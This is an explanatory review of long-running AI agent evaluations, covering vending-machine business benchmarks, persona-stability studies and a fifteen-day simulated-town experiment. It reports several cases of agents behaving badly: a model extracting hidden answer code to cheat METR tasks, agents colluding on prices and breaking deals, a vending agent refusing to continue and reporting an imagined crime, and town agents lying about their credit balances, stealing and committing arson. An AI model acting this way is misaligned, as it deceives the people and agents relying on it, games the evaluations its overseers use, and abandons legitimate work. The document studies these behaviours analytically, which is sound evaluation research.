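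Mittal's tasks are artificial, most of the models date from 2024, and each figure for the chain of links appears to come from only 15 attempts. Mittal's projections for longer tasks also don't match the formula behind them. An average reliability of 0.61 per step would give a success rate of about 2% after eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%.

### Survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of agents have not yet failed at each point in a run. It starts at 100% and drops whenever an agent fails. The usual way to calculate it, the Kaplan–Meier method, can also handle agents whose runs stop for other reasons. Suppose one of ten agents fails on day 3, a server crash ends another's run on day 5, and one of the remaining eight fails on day 9. The estimated share surviving past day 9 is 9/10 × 7/8, or 79%. The agent in the crash counts as working until day 5 and then leaves the calculation.

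Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted a well-known experiment on children's self-control. At each of 20 steps, the agent could eat a marshmallow, which ended the run, or keep waiting. If it waited until the end, it got two marshmallows. They drew survival curves for 84,540 runs with models from eight families.

At the first step, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow, and 82.4% waited through all 20 steps. These figures imply an average risk of about 0.7% per step after the first, so the typical agent was most likely to fail at the beginning. The success rate would still have been 82.4% if all the failures had come at the end.

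The curves also differed between models. GPT-4o mini almost never ate early, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to fail at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second wave of failures late in the run. Late failures are more dangerous for a village that has to last three weeks, because a short trial wouldn't reveal them.

Compared with agents playing adults, the odds of eating at any given step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing children and 5.60 times as high for agents playing seniors. But an agent playing a child may be acting in character when it eats the marshmallow. In the study, this counts as a failure to stick to a commitment, but a researcher who wants believable characters might count it as a success.

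Agents that failed late were more likely to say they were tired or bored of waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were probably reproducing the way people write about self-control, and don't claim that the models wore out. Making agents question themselves before each choice didn't help and slightly raised the odds of eating.

Twenty steps is very short for a simulated society. At the pace of those two Emergence World agents, this test would take less than two hours.

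To draw a survival curve for a village, a researcher would first have to define failure, for example as starvation, which happened in the Emergence World town that ran on GPT-5-mini. Ten deaths in one famine are closer to one event than to ten, so the researcher would still need several runs. A curve of first failures also can't show whether agents recover, so to see that the researcher would plot the share of agents in working order at each moment.

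### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, tested whether an agent could keep a simple business going for months. Each agent started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent had to find products, order them by email, set prices and tell a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies, and sales depended on price, weather and day of the week.

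Each of these jobs is easy, so the test mostly measures whether an agent can keep doing them. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent couldn't pay its fee for ten days in a row. The prompt contained the latest 30,000 tokens of history, and the agent could save notes outside the prompt. The table shows some of the results, with five runs per model.

| Business run by | Average final worth | Worst final worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
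|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more than twice as much as the person on average, but it increased its worth in only three of its five runs, and in at least one it sold nothing. Backlund and Petersson expect that people would vary much less, but they couldn't check this because only one person played, for five hours.

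The study has no scripted baseline, but a program that did nothing would be easy to add. Claude 3.5 Haiku's figures imply that its runs lasted about 62 days. Over that time, the program would pay $124 in fees and end with $376, slightly more than Haiku's average.

### How the runs collapsed

Most of the collapses began with a small false belief. When a supplier's email gave a delivery date, the agent assumed that morning that the goods had already arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine, and the second agent reported an error because the goods weren't there yet. The first agent could have waited for the delivery email or checked again later.

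In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI and refused to continue. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier increasingly furious emails about goods that had in fact arrived, and shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool to do so.

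Agents rarely recovered. One exception was a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had announced its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents collapsed when their 30,000-token history filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet filled its history after 51 days on average and kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its history was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the history filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length alone can't explain the collapses.

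The correlation is weak evidence because with only nine models, the true value could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Three of the Gemini models also stopped selling within a week after their history filled up. At that point the harness starts to drop old messages, so an agent might fail because it has lost its record of an order, even though its prompt has stopped growing. Sonnet and Haiku are more convincing cases because the timing doesn't fit a failure caused by a full history.

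In a further test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more history in their prompts did worse, but Mittal found that success fell faster when the agent had a shortened history. The results may differ because a vending agent can look up a stock count it has lost, while an agent in Mittal's task can't look up a lost account balance.

### From one machine to a simulated year

Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, lasts a simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, but nobody appears to have tested that estimate by playing the full year.

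In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, both starting from $500. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 was competing with two other models on the same street, so its score isn't directly comparable with the February scores.

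These averages suggest that newer agents often keep a business going far longer than those of 2025 did. But an agent that earned a little every week could finish with the same balance as one that earned everything by March and then stopped. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with several vending sites, also argues that final totals reveal little about why agents fail, and tracks how performance changes over time.

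In the August competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This may have been a deliberate way to win customers, though in a log it would look like a forgotten commitment. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to check whether the agreement was still in the agent's prompt when it cut the price.

Vending-Bench 2 is long for a test of this kind. AI Engineer (2026) reproduces an Andon Labs slide that lists about 2,000 turns per run for Vending-Bench 2 and 175 or fewer for the other tests on the slide. Each of the two Emergence World agents took about twice as many actions as Vending-Bench 2 has turns.

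### The modelled figures in *Agent Drift*

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when groups of agents drift, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures, which Rath describes as projections, come from 847 simulated business workflows. Rath modelled the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models instead of observing agents.

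A simulation like this calculates the consequences of an assumed rate of decline, so it can't show how quickly deployed agents decline. The same limit applies to Rath's estimate that three countermeasures together would reduce drift by 81.5%.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts the simulated systems by a 12-component stability index that includes how often a human has to step in, then finds that the systems with low stability need more human intervention.

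The index is more useful as a list of things to log, including which tools an agent uses and in what order, how many messages it takes to hand over a task, and how long its outputs are. Rath compares each system with its own first 20 interactions, and a researcher could do the same with Marta.

### What METR's time horizon measures

Claims that a model can handle tasks lasting a given number of hours usually come from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and has each model attempt the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

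*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour figure is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set.

In May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*), so the test couldn't measure how much higher the true figure was. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer (METR, 2026). METR doesn't consider any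 of the figures for this model reliable.

METR released a new version of the test in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models lagged on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

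The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

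A horizon of 16 hours means that an agent has an even chance of completing a single task that would take a person 16 hours. It doesn't mean that the agent can be left alone in a village for that long. If the tasks were independent, the chance of completing ten in a row would be about one in a thousand, but a villager who fails can often try again the next day. The horizon alone doesn't measure how often an agent would notice the failure and fix it.

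METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic check. A simulated village has no such goal or check, and the other agents keep changing it. Even ordinary office work may be too messy for METR's time horizon to apply. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

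Most of what a villager has to do is also easy. Eating takes Marta a minute, far below the horizon of any recent model, but she has to notice every day for three weeks that she is hungry, even when she is busy with the railway. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. A longer horizon shows that a model can string together more steps within one task, but not that it will remember a small daily task for weeks.

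## Testing whether agents stay in character

Marta, the invented ferry pilot, could pass every test of progress even if she no longer behaved like the same person. To test for that, a researcher first has to decide what about her should stay the same.

### Four things that can stay the same

| What stays the same | How to test it | How Marta could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | Ask her who she is | She calls herself a community organiser |
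| Behaviour | Record what she does in similar situations | She gives her tools to anyone who asks |
| Stated values | Ask what she thinks is right, or infer it from her arguments | She used to defend private property and now wants the village to share everything |
| Facts about the story | Compare what she says with what has happened | She says her shed never burned down |

Passing one of these tests doesn't mean passing the others. Self-description is the easiest to pass, because a harness that puts the persona in every prompt also gives the model the answer. Marta can read in her prompt that she is tight with money and repeat it while handing out her tools. Behaviour can stay constant for a bad reason, such as the agent doing the same thing in every situation. Marta could also remember every detail of the fire after abandoning all her values.

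Some change is believable. If Tomas spends a week rebuilding the shed, Marta should become friendlier towards him, but a score that only measures her distance from her original persona would penalize this as much as a change with no cause.

To test whether Marta softens because Tomas rebuilds the shed, a researcher could copy the village just before he starts, stop him in one copy, and run both versions several times. If she softens only when he rebuilds it, his work explains the change. If she softens either way, the cause is something else, such as the model's tendency to be agreeable.

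### Profiles that agents can edit

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite their own personas and records what they change. It puts 25 characters in a desert of 50 by 50 squares, including a medic who won't refuse aid to the dying and a raider who despises weakness. Each agent uses one, two or three units of water per step, depending on the run, and dies when it runs out. Agents can trade, talk, search for supplies or attack one another, and the program doesn't stop them from breaking their own moral rules.

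Each agent has two profiles, which list its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The original profile never changes. The current profile starts as a copy, and the agent can edit it only during reflection, which starts when the combined importance of recent events passes a set threshold, as in Smallville. The model then receives both profiles and some important memories, and either revises the current profile or leaves it unchanged. The harness is also designed to save the current profile at set times, so that the record includes periods when the agent made no changes.

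The main experiment had nine runs of up to 300 steps, three at each water cost, all with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, wrote "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Drusa, a cult leader, added a rule against using spiritual language to hide a desire for power.

The prompt encourages these lines that sound like self-knowledge. It shows the model two descriptions of the same character and asks whether the character has changed, though it doesn't mention self-deception. A new line also doesn't show that the agent will act differently. In one run, a water trader named Hale revised his profile five times, distinguished reorganising from really changing, and described himself as "capable of self-deception", but he completed no trades.

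Counting added boundaries can also overstate how much characters' morals have improved. In one run at the lowest water cost, the seven most ruthless characters gained a net nine boundaries, but the gain fell to one after Ng and colleagues merged near-duplicates and set aside boundaries that weren't about protecting others.

A second experiment varied the reflection threshold in three runs of 40 steps, with 25 agents each.

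| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average step of first revision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 |

How often agents change therefore depends partly on the threshold the designer picks, and a rate of identity drift means little without it. The ruthless characters gained two rules protecting others at thresholds 40 and 80, and none at 150, but with only eight revisions, the experiment can't show whether the threshold also affects what the agents change.

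Early deaths make the results harder to interpret. In the first run at each water cost, three of the 25 agents survived at the lowest setting and none at the higher ones. Survival was possible, because a simple program with perfect navigation lasted all 300 steps. Nine agents changed their boundaries at the lowest setting, compared with four at each of the others. But an agent that dies early has no time to collect the memories that trigger a reflection, and Hale died before his first reflection in six of the nine runs. The unchanged profiles thus include those of agents that never had a chance to edit them, so the lower counts don't show that hardship makes agents hold on to their identity.

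Ng and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. They noticed the self-deception theme only after the runs, and no independent coder has checked it. They sorted boundaries into types using keywords and one person's corrections. The scheduled snapshots were incomplete in the nine long runs, so the analysis of those runs relies mostly on records of the revisions. All the runs used the same 25 characters.

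The study also had no control without personas. A ruthless character that adds a kind rule may be responding to the desert, to seeing its two profiles, or to its model's training in being helpful. Running agents without a persona in the same desert would show which rules the model adds anyway.

### What agents report and what observers see

Psychologists often assess a patient by asking both the patient and someone who knows them. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) did the same with language models in *Stable Personas*. They told seven models to play a person with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or gave them no persona. Each model described its workday over 18 turns to a partner that only asked neutral questions.

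After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three language models that couldn't see the persona rated the conversation so far on the observer's version of the same questionnaire. Both scores range from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
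| Moderate signs | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Weak signs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports barely changed, but observers saw the strong and moderate personas fade. The self-reports are weak evidence of a stable character, because the models could still read the persona when they answered. The last row gives another reason to doubt self-reports, since models without a persona reported a moderate level of symptoms but observers found almost none in what they wrote.

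The fading might have a cause other than a change of character. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have moved to subjects where symptoms were less likely to appear, that the neutral partner may have given the models little to react to, or that raters may judge longer texts differently.

However, the table may understate the fading, because the observers rated the whole conversation so far each time. For strong personas, their average rating fell from 17.5 to 15.3 to 14.0. If they weighted every turn equally, the last six turns alone would score about 11.4.

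Five psychologists rated 20 of the models' workday stories and agreed closely with the language-model raters. But those were single stories. In the long conversations, agreement among the language-model raters fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The choice of model made a large difference. With strong personas, the observers' score fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A designer could run this test on several models before choosing one for a long simulation.

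### Whether a persona shapes decisions

Describing a workday involves no decisions, so it doesn't show whether a model would make the choices its persona would. *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested choices by having agents trade shares. Each agent played an investor who was overconfident, hated losses or followed the crowd. For 102 trading days in 2025, it read the real price and news for Apple or Tesla and chose to buy, hold or sell. The market was the same for every agent, but each also saw the results of its own earlier choices. The test used four models and three ways of presenting the persona, with five runs for each combination of model, presentation, investor type and stock, making 360 runs in total.

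If personas shape decisions, two runs with the same persona should be more alike than two runs with different ones. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated

ratio = average difference between personas / average difference within a persona

Suppose two overconfident investors choose differently on 10% of days, while an overconfident and a loss-averse investor choose differently on 40%. The ratio is then 4. A ratio of about 1 would mean the persona makes no difference. With a plain description of the persona, the ratio for actions ranged from 2.4 to 14.2, so the personas clearly affected what the agents did.

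Two of the three personas also had the expected effect. Compared with agents that had no persona, overconfident investors were 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points more likely to buy or sell rather than hold, depending on the model and stock. Investors who followed the crowd were 32.3 to 66.7 points more likely to buy after a price rise or sell after a fall. Wang and colleagues expected loss-averse investors to hold more often after a loss, but these agents didn't reliably do so.

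A high ratio can come from an agent that has stopped making decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing an overconfident investor in Tesla, bought on all 102 days in all five runs. It was perfectly consistent and easy to tell apart from the other investors, but it ignored the news. The less varied the agents' actions were, the higher the ratio for their investment results tended to be.

GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. Its persona changed how it traded, but its behavior varied widely between runs. The results of its overconfident investors in Tesla had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across runs with the same persona and market.

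Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models a worked example, having them reason step by step, and training one model on 2,202 examples of decisions made in character. All three changed the agents' behaviour, but none reliably prevented either problem. When the trained model played a loss-averse investor, it held almost every day, neither buying nor selling.

The ratio compares whole runs, so it can't show whether an investor acted less in character in May than in January. A researcher could calculate it for each month to find out.

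### Few changes of mind, but a different population

A social scientist may care more about the mix of opinions in a population than about any one agent. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. They placed each persona on two scales from research on that survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

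The agents held about six conversations each, in pairs, on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the harness added a summary to the agent's memory, including any change in the agent's views. A language model then judged each agent's values from what the agent had said.

| Model | Fitted their assigned values at the start | Changed values later |
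|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the strict measure, which doesn't accept a balanced position from an agent that was assigned to one side. On a more lenient measure, between 0.8% and 2.4% of agents changed.

Few agents changed their values, but the population's mix of values still ended up far from the survey's. The share who were both traditional and survival-minded should have been 10.3%, but by the end it was 18.4% with GPT-4o, 37.2% with Gemini and 39.2% with Gemma. People with balanced views on both scales should have made up 19.8%, but their share fell to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini and 6.6% with Gemma.

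Both results can be true because the drift measure compares an agent with its own first two conversations, while the population measure compares the agents with the survey. In the following example of 100 agents, the first and last columns are the rounded Gemini figures, and the middle column is invented.

| Values | Assigned from the survey | Expressed in the first two conversations | Expressed by the end |
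|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional and survival-minded | 10 | 35 | 37 |
| Balanced on both scales | 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Any other combination | 70 | 56 | 55 |

Suppose that only four agents change after their first two conversations. Three join the traditional, survival-minded group, one from the balanced group and two from the others, and one agent leaves it. The drift rate is 4%, but the group has 37 members instead of the 10 assigned to it. Of the 27 extra members, 25 were there from the beginning, because the model never expressed the values in their personas. A researcher who tested only for drift would miss those 25.

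The drift rates may also be too low, because Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two. With about six conversations per agent, the first two make up about a third of that history. Atif and colleagues also treat all their percentages as approximate, because judging somebody's values from a conversation is subjective.

Low drift can be realistic, since long-term studies find that people's values are also fairly stable. But many agents consistently held the wrong values, which neither a longer run nor a better memory would fix.

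Removing details such as age, country, religion and job from the personas raised the share of agents who fitted their assigned values at the start. In a test with 82 agents, it rose to 71.0% with GPT-4o and 68.3% with Gemini. The details may have evoked stereotypes, such as what an elderly farmer believes, that overrode the assigned values. Leaving them out is a problem for social scientists, who often want to know what people in a particular group think. Agents told to be persuasive were also much more likely to depart from their values, perhaps because the model then favoured the arguments most likely to win.

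### Stories that contradict themselves

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can keep the facts of a story consistent. The model narrates and runs an interactive story, like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game. The test, NCP-Bench, has 100 stories taken from film plots. Each comes with a list of starting facts and a list of commitments, for example that an alliance must form before anyone can betray it.

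A second language model acts as a difficult player, who might accuse a suspect without evidence or try to skip ahead. A third checks every reply from the narrator and adds new facts to the list. In one example, the narrator put a character on a bridge and later had him standing in a doorway, without explaining how he got there. The run ends at the first confirmed contradiction or the first reply that ignores what the player did.

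The best narrator, GPT-5.2, kept 42% of its stories free of such errors through 20 turns, which implies an average error risk of about 4% per turn. Across all 600 runs with six models, only 3.5% reached turn 100 without an error, and most of those still hadn't delivered everything the plot required. Contradicted facts were the most common problem, occurring in 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model.

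The difficult player explained only some of the failures. With a cooperative player, 19 of GPT-4o-mini's 100 stories reached turn 100, compared with three when the player was difficult.

A narrator can also avoid contradictions by letting little happen. GPT-5.2 lasted 33 turns on average but covered only 10% of the plot, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and covered 15%. The test is strict because it stops at the first error and gives the narrator no chance to correct it. The result also depends somewhat on which model checks the stories. None of GPT-4o-mini's 100 stories passed when GPT-5.2 was the checker, but five passed with either of two other models.

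One advantage of a Minecraft village over these stories is that the game tracks everyone's location, so Marta can't move to a doorway by describing herself in one. But it doesn't track promises, friendships or what happened last week, so she can contradict those as easily as a narrator can.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to repeat the persona in every prompt, as Emergence World does with its agents' roles. This keeps the persona from getting lost but doesn't ensure that the agent acts on it. The investors in *THEATRON* had their personas in the prompt throughout, and some still bought every day.

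Better memory helps with some kinds of consistency and can harm others. Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system called HiAgent, which condenses older parts of the story into summaries. The share of stories with a broken commitment fell from 26% to 4%. Contradicted facts were about as common as before, but the share of stories in which the narrator ignored the player's action rose from 13% to 38%. They suspect that the summaries lose details of what the player did.

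Another approach is to store an agent's identity separately from its experiences, as *RELATE-Sim* does with its couples' traits. *ID-RAG* (Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues, 2025) keeps a record of short facts about the agent, such as "Alice is politically conservative". At each step, before the agent acts, a language model chooses which kinds of facts are relevant to the current situation, such as values or political views. The harness then retrieves the matching facts and adds them to the prompt as sentences.

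Platnick and colleagues tested whether agents stay in character in a simulated mayoral election, in which Alice ran against Bob, a progressive. They compared three versions of the two candidates. In one, the candidates inferred their identities from their memories. In another, their prompts always included their full identity records. In the third, they used ID-RAG to retrieve parts of those records. The researchers ran each version four times with each of three models.

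At every step, the candidates answered 20 questions about themselves, and a program scored how closely the meaning of their answers matched the record, with a maximum score of 1. With GPT-4o mini, ID-RAG raised Alice's score at the last step from 0.51 to 0.58 and Bob's from 0.52 to 0.60. The gain is modest, given that these agents could consult the record, the source of the correct answers, during the quiz.

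A language model also rated how well the candidates' actions fitted their identities. ID-RAG improved Alice's ratings with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, though the full record improved them more. These ratings have the same weakness as the ratio in *THEATRON*. Agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored about 9 out of 10 in every version, mostly because they were stuck in repetitive conversations.

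The clearest gain was in speed, which Platnick and colleagues attribute to fewer circular conversations.

| Model | Identity inferred from memory | ID-RAG | Full record in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 minutes | 19% less | 41% less |
| GPT-4o mini | 524 minutes | 58% less | 22% less |

With the stronger model, including the whole record worked better than retrieving parts of it. Alice's record contains only 16 links between facts and would fit in a paragraph. Retrieval should matter more when a record is too long to include in full, but this experiment didn't test that.

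The test was also very short. Each run had seven one-hour steps, while three weeks in Marta's village would take 504. An agent that drifts slowly could easily pass a seven-hour test, and with only four runs per version, chance could have strongly affected the results.

### The cost of a fixed identity

The identity records in *ID-RAG* never changed during a run. Platnick and colleagues describe a way to update them but hadn't built it. If Marta's record says that she distrusts Tomas, the harness may retrieve that line every time he appears, even after he has rebuilt her shed. She would do well on a test of drift but be a poor simulation of a person, because her opinion of Tomas wouldn't respond to what he does.

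A designer could lock some parts of the record, such as Marta's past as a ferry pilot, and leave others open, such as her opinion of Tomas. The harness could accept only edits that cite a supporting event, which would prevent some unexplained changes and let a researcher trace the rest. Platnick and colleagues propose something similar, in which each update carries a confidence score and a note of its source. A researcher would still have to check what Marta does after an edit, because she might write that she has forgiven Tomas and then refuse to sell him rails.

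## A fifteen-day test in five simulated towns

Emergence World ran for about two weeks, long enough for slow changes to show. Its developer, Emergence AI, builds autonomous agents for businesses and systems that coordinate those agents, according to Verdict. In spring 2026 the company ran five copies of the same town with ten agents each. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

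### How a town worked

The same ten characters lived in every town, including the risk researcher Kade, the resource manager Flora and the conflict mediator Anchor. Besides its three memory stores, each agent had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to go to the library to look something up.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging it costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits. To earn more, agents present their achievements every few days, and the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits away or steal them. A thief takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, and the victim and anyone nearby learn who did it.

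Any agent can propose a change at the town hall, and a proposal passes with 70% of the vote. Proposals can add a law or a tool, transfer credits, or create or delete an agent. A separate language-model agent, the Town Hall Administrator, carries out the decision.

The rules are inconsistent about crime. The prompt states that physical violence is criminal, but the same paragraph lists punching and intimidating others as ways to raise Influence, one of the agent's needs. The description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme crime, then tells the agent to use it only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Anchor's role description recommends "physical confrontations". Akkil and colleagues included such tools to create moral dilemmas. Every town had the same text, so the text alone can't explain why the towns turned out differently. But because the text is inconsistent,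 the number of offences reveals little about how the agents would behave under a plain ban.

Akkil and colleagues describe the model as the only thing that varied between towns, but each agent's prompt also includes the name of the model that powers its "brain". An agent running on Grok may therefore have acted partly on descriptions of Grok in its training text. The researchers could test this by giving some agents the wrong model name.

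### Who survived

The table combines figures from the paper and from the company's blog post. Offences are punches, thefts and arson.

| Town | Alive at the end | Offences | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Around 55% in favour | 15 |
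| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | Few before the town died | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |

An agent can die only by running out of energy or by being voted out, so the deaths in Grok's town don't mean that its agents killed one another. Gemini's town had the most offences and no deaths. All the agents in GPT-5-mini's town died because they didn't do what they needed to survive, though they had committed only two offences. Grok's and Gemini's towns both averaged about 46 offences a day over the days they lasted.

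Violence may still have contributed to the deaths in Grok's town. Theft takes credits an agent needs to recharge, and a fire closes a building for four hours, so an agent whose home is burning can't recharge there. Akkil and colleagues don't trace the deaths to theft or fire.

The researchers define a collapse as a town losing more than half of its agents. Three towns meet that definition, but they apply the label only to Grok's. They call the mixed town complex and GPT-5-mini's dysfunctional, although their definition of dysfunctional requires an intact population.

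The 98% approval rate in Claude's town, which Akkil and colleagues interpret as a sign of rubber-stamping, would look high even if a few agents regularly disagreed. The proposer counts as a yes, so a proposal passes automatically once six other agents vote for it. If voting then closes, up to three opponents may never get to vote. The town averaged 5.7 votes per proposal, which fits this explanation. Even so, the agents may well have agreed about nearly everything.

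Akkil and colleagues also describe the first day's laws in Claude's town, including Flora's tax on inactive agents, as spontaneous. But Flora's role description tells her to push for taxes and penalties and to make doing nothing expensive, so she was following her instructions, much as Altera's anti-tax influencer was. It is more informative that the other agents passed her tax within a day.

Some agents did keep working for the whole run. On day 12, Lovely, a Claude agent in the mixed town, published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It cited four earlier papers by residents and made four predictions with probabilities. Akkil and colleagues didn't check her numbers, and the prompt calls science the "richest calling" in town, but an agent that had lost track of its work probably couldn't have written the analysis. The agents made less progress in expanding what they could do, adding only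 two tools of their own across all five towns and using them nine times in total.

### Lies that the offence count missed

Angelo (2026), in the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported that Claude's town was the safest. It was the safest in terms of punches, thefts and fires, but the paper also reports more confirmed lies there than in any other town.

Typically, an agent told others that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit, while the town's ledger showed that it still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases in Claude's town, seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. Every prompt includes the agent's current balance, which makes an honest mistake less likely, though a model can overlook part of its prompt.

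The 18 cases represent fewer than 18 separate schemes, because the same claim made to five agents counts as five cases. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 statements flagged in Claude's town came from about six episodes. Grok's town lasted only four days, so its four cases come to one a day, compared with 1.2 a day in Claude's. The cases show that agents can obey the rules on violence and property and still deceive one another, but there are too few to show that Claude's agents were the least honest.

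The other 11 flagged statements in Claude's town were part of experiments in which the agents planned to spread claims they knew to be false and measure how the town reacted. Akkil and colleagues leave these out of the 18 because it is debatable whether a declared experiment is a violation.

It is also unclear whether the lies broke a rule. Akkil and colleagues say in one place that the agents were explicitly told not to deceive, but elsewhere they classify deception as misconduct that breaks no explicit rule. The prompt and the constitution printed in the paper don't mention deception.

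The timing of the problems is one of the best arguments for long tests. Nothing in Claude's town was flagged in the first nine days. The first two flagged statements came on day 10, and there were 29 by the end. Akkil and colleagues conclude that each town's outcome was essentially fixed within the first week. That is clearly true of the two towns that had died out by then, but a one-week test would have missed the lies in Claude's town and the deaths in the mixed town, where seven agents had died by around day 11.

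### Checking the judge

To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five towns in batches of 50 and flag any that looked like violence, theft, arson, deception or hoarding. They then checked each deception flag against the ledger, the votes and the action log.

| Town | Confirmed | False alarms | Impossible to check | All deception flags |
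|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18, plus 11 experiments | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

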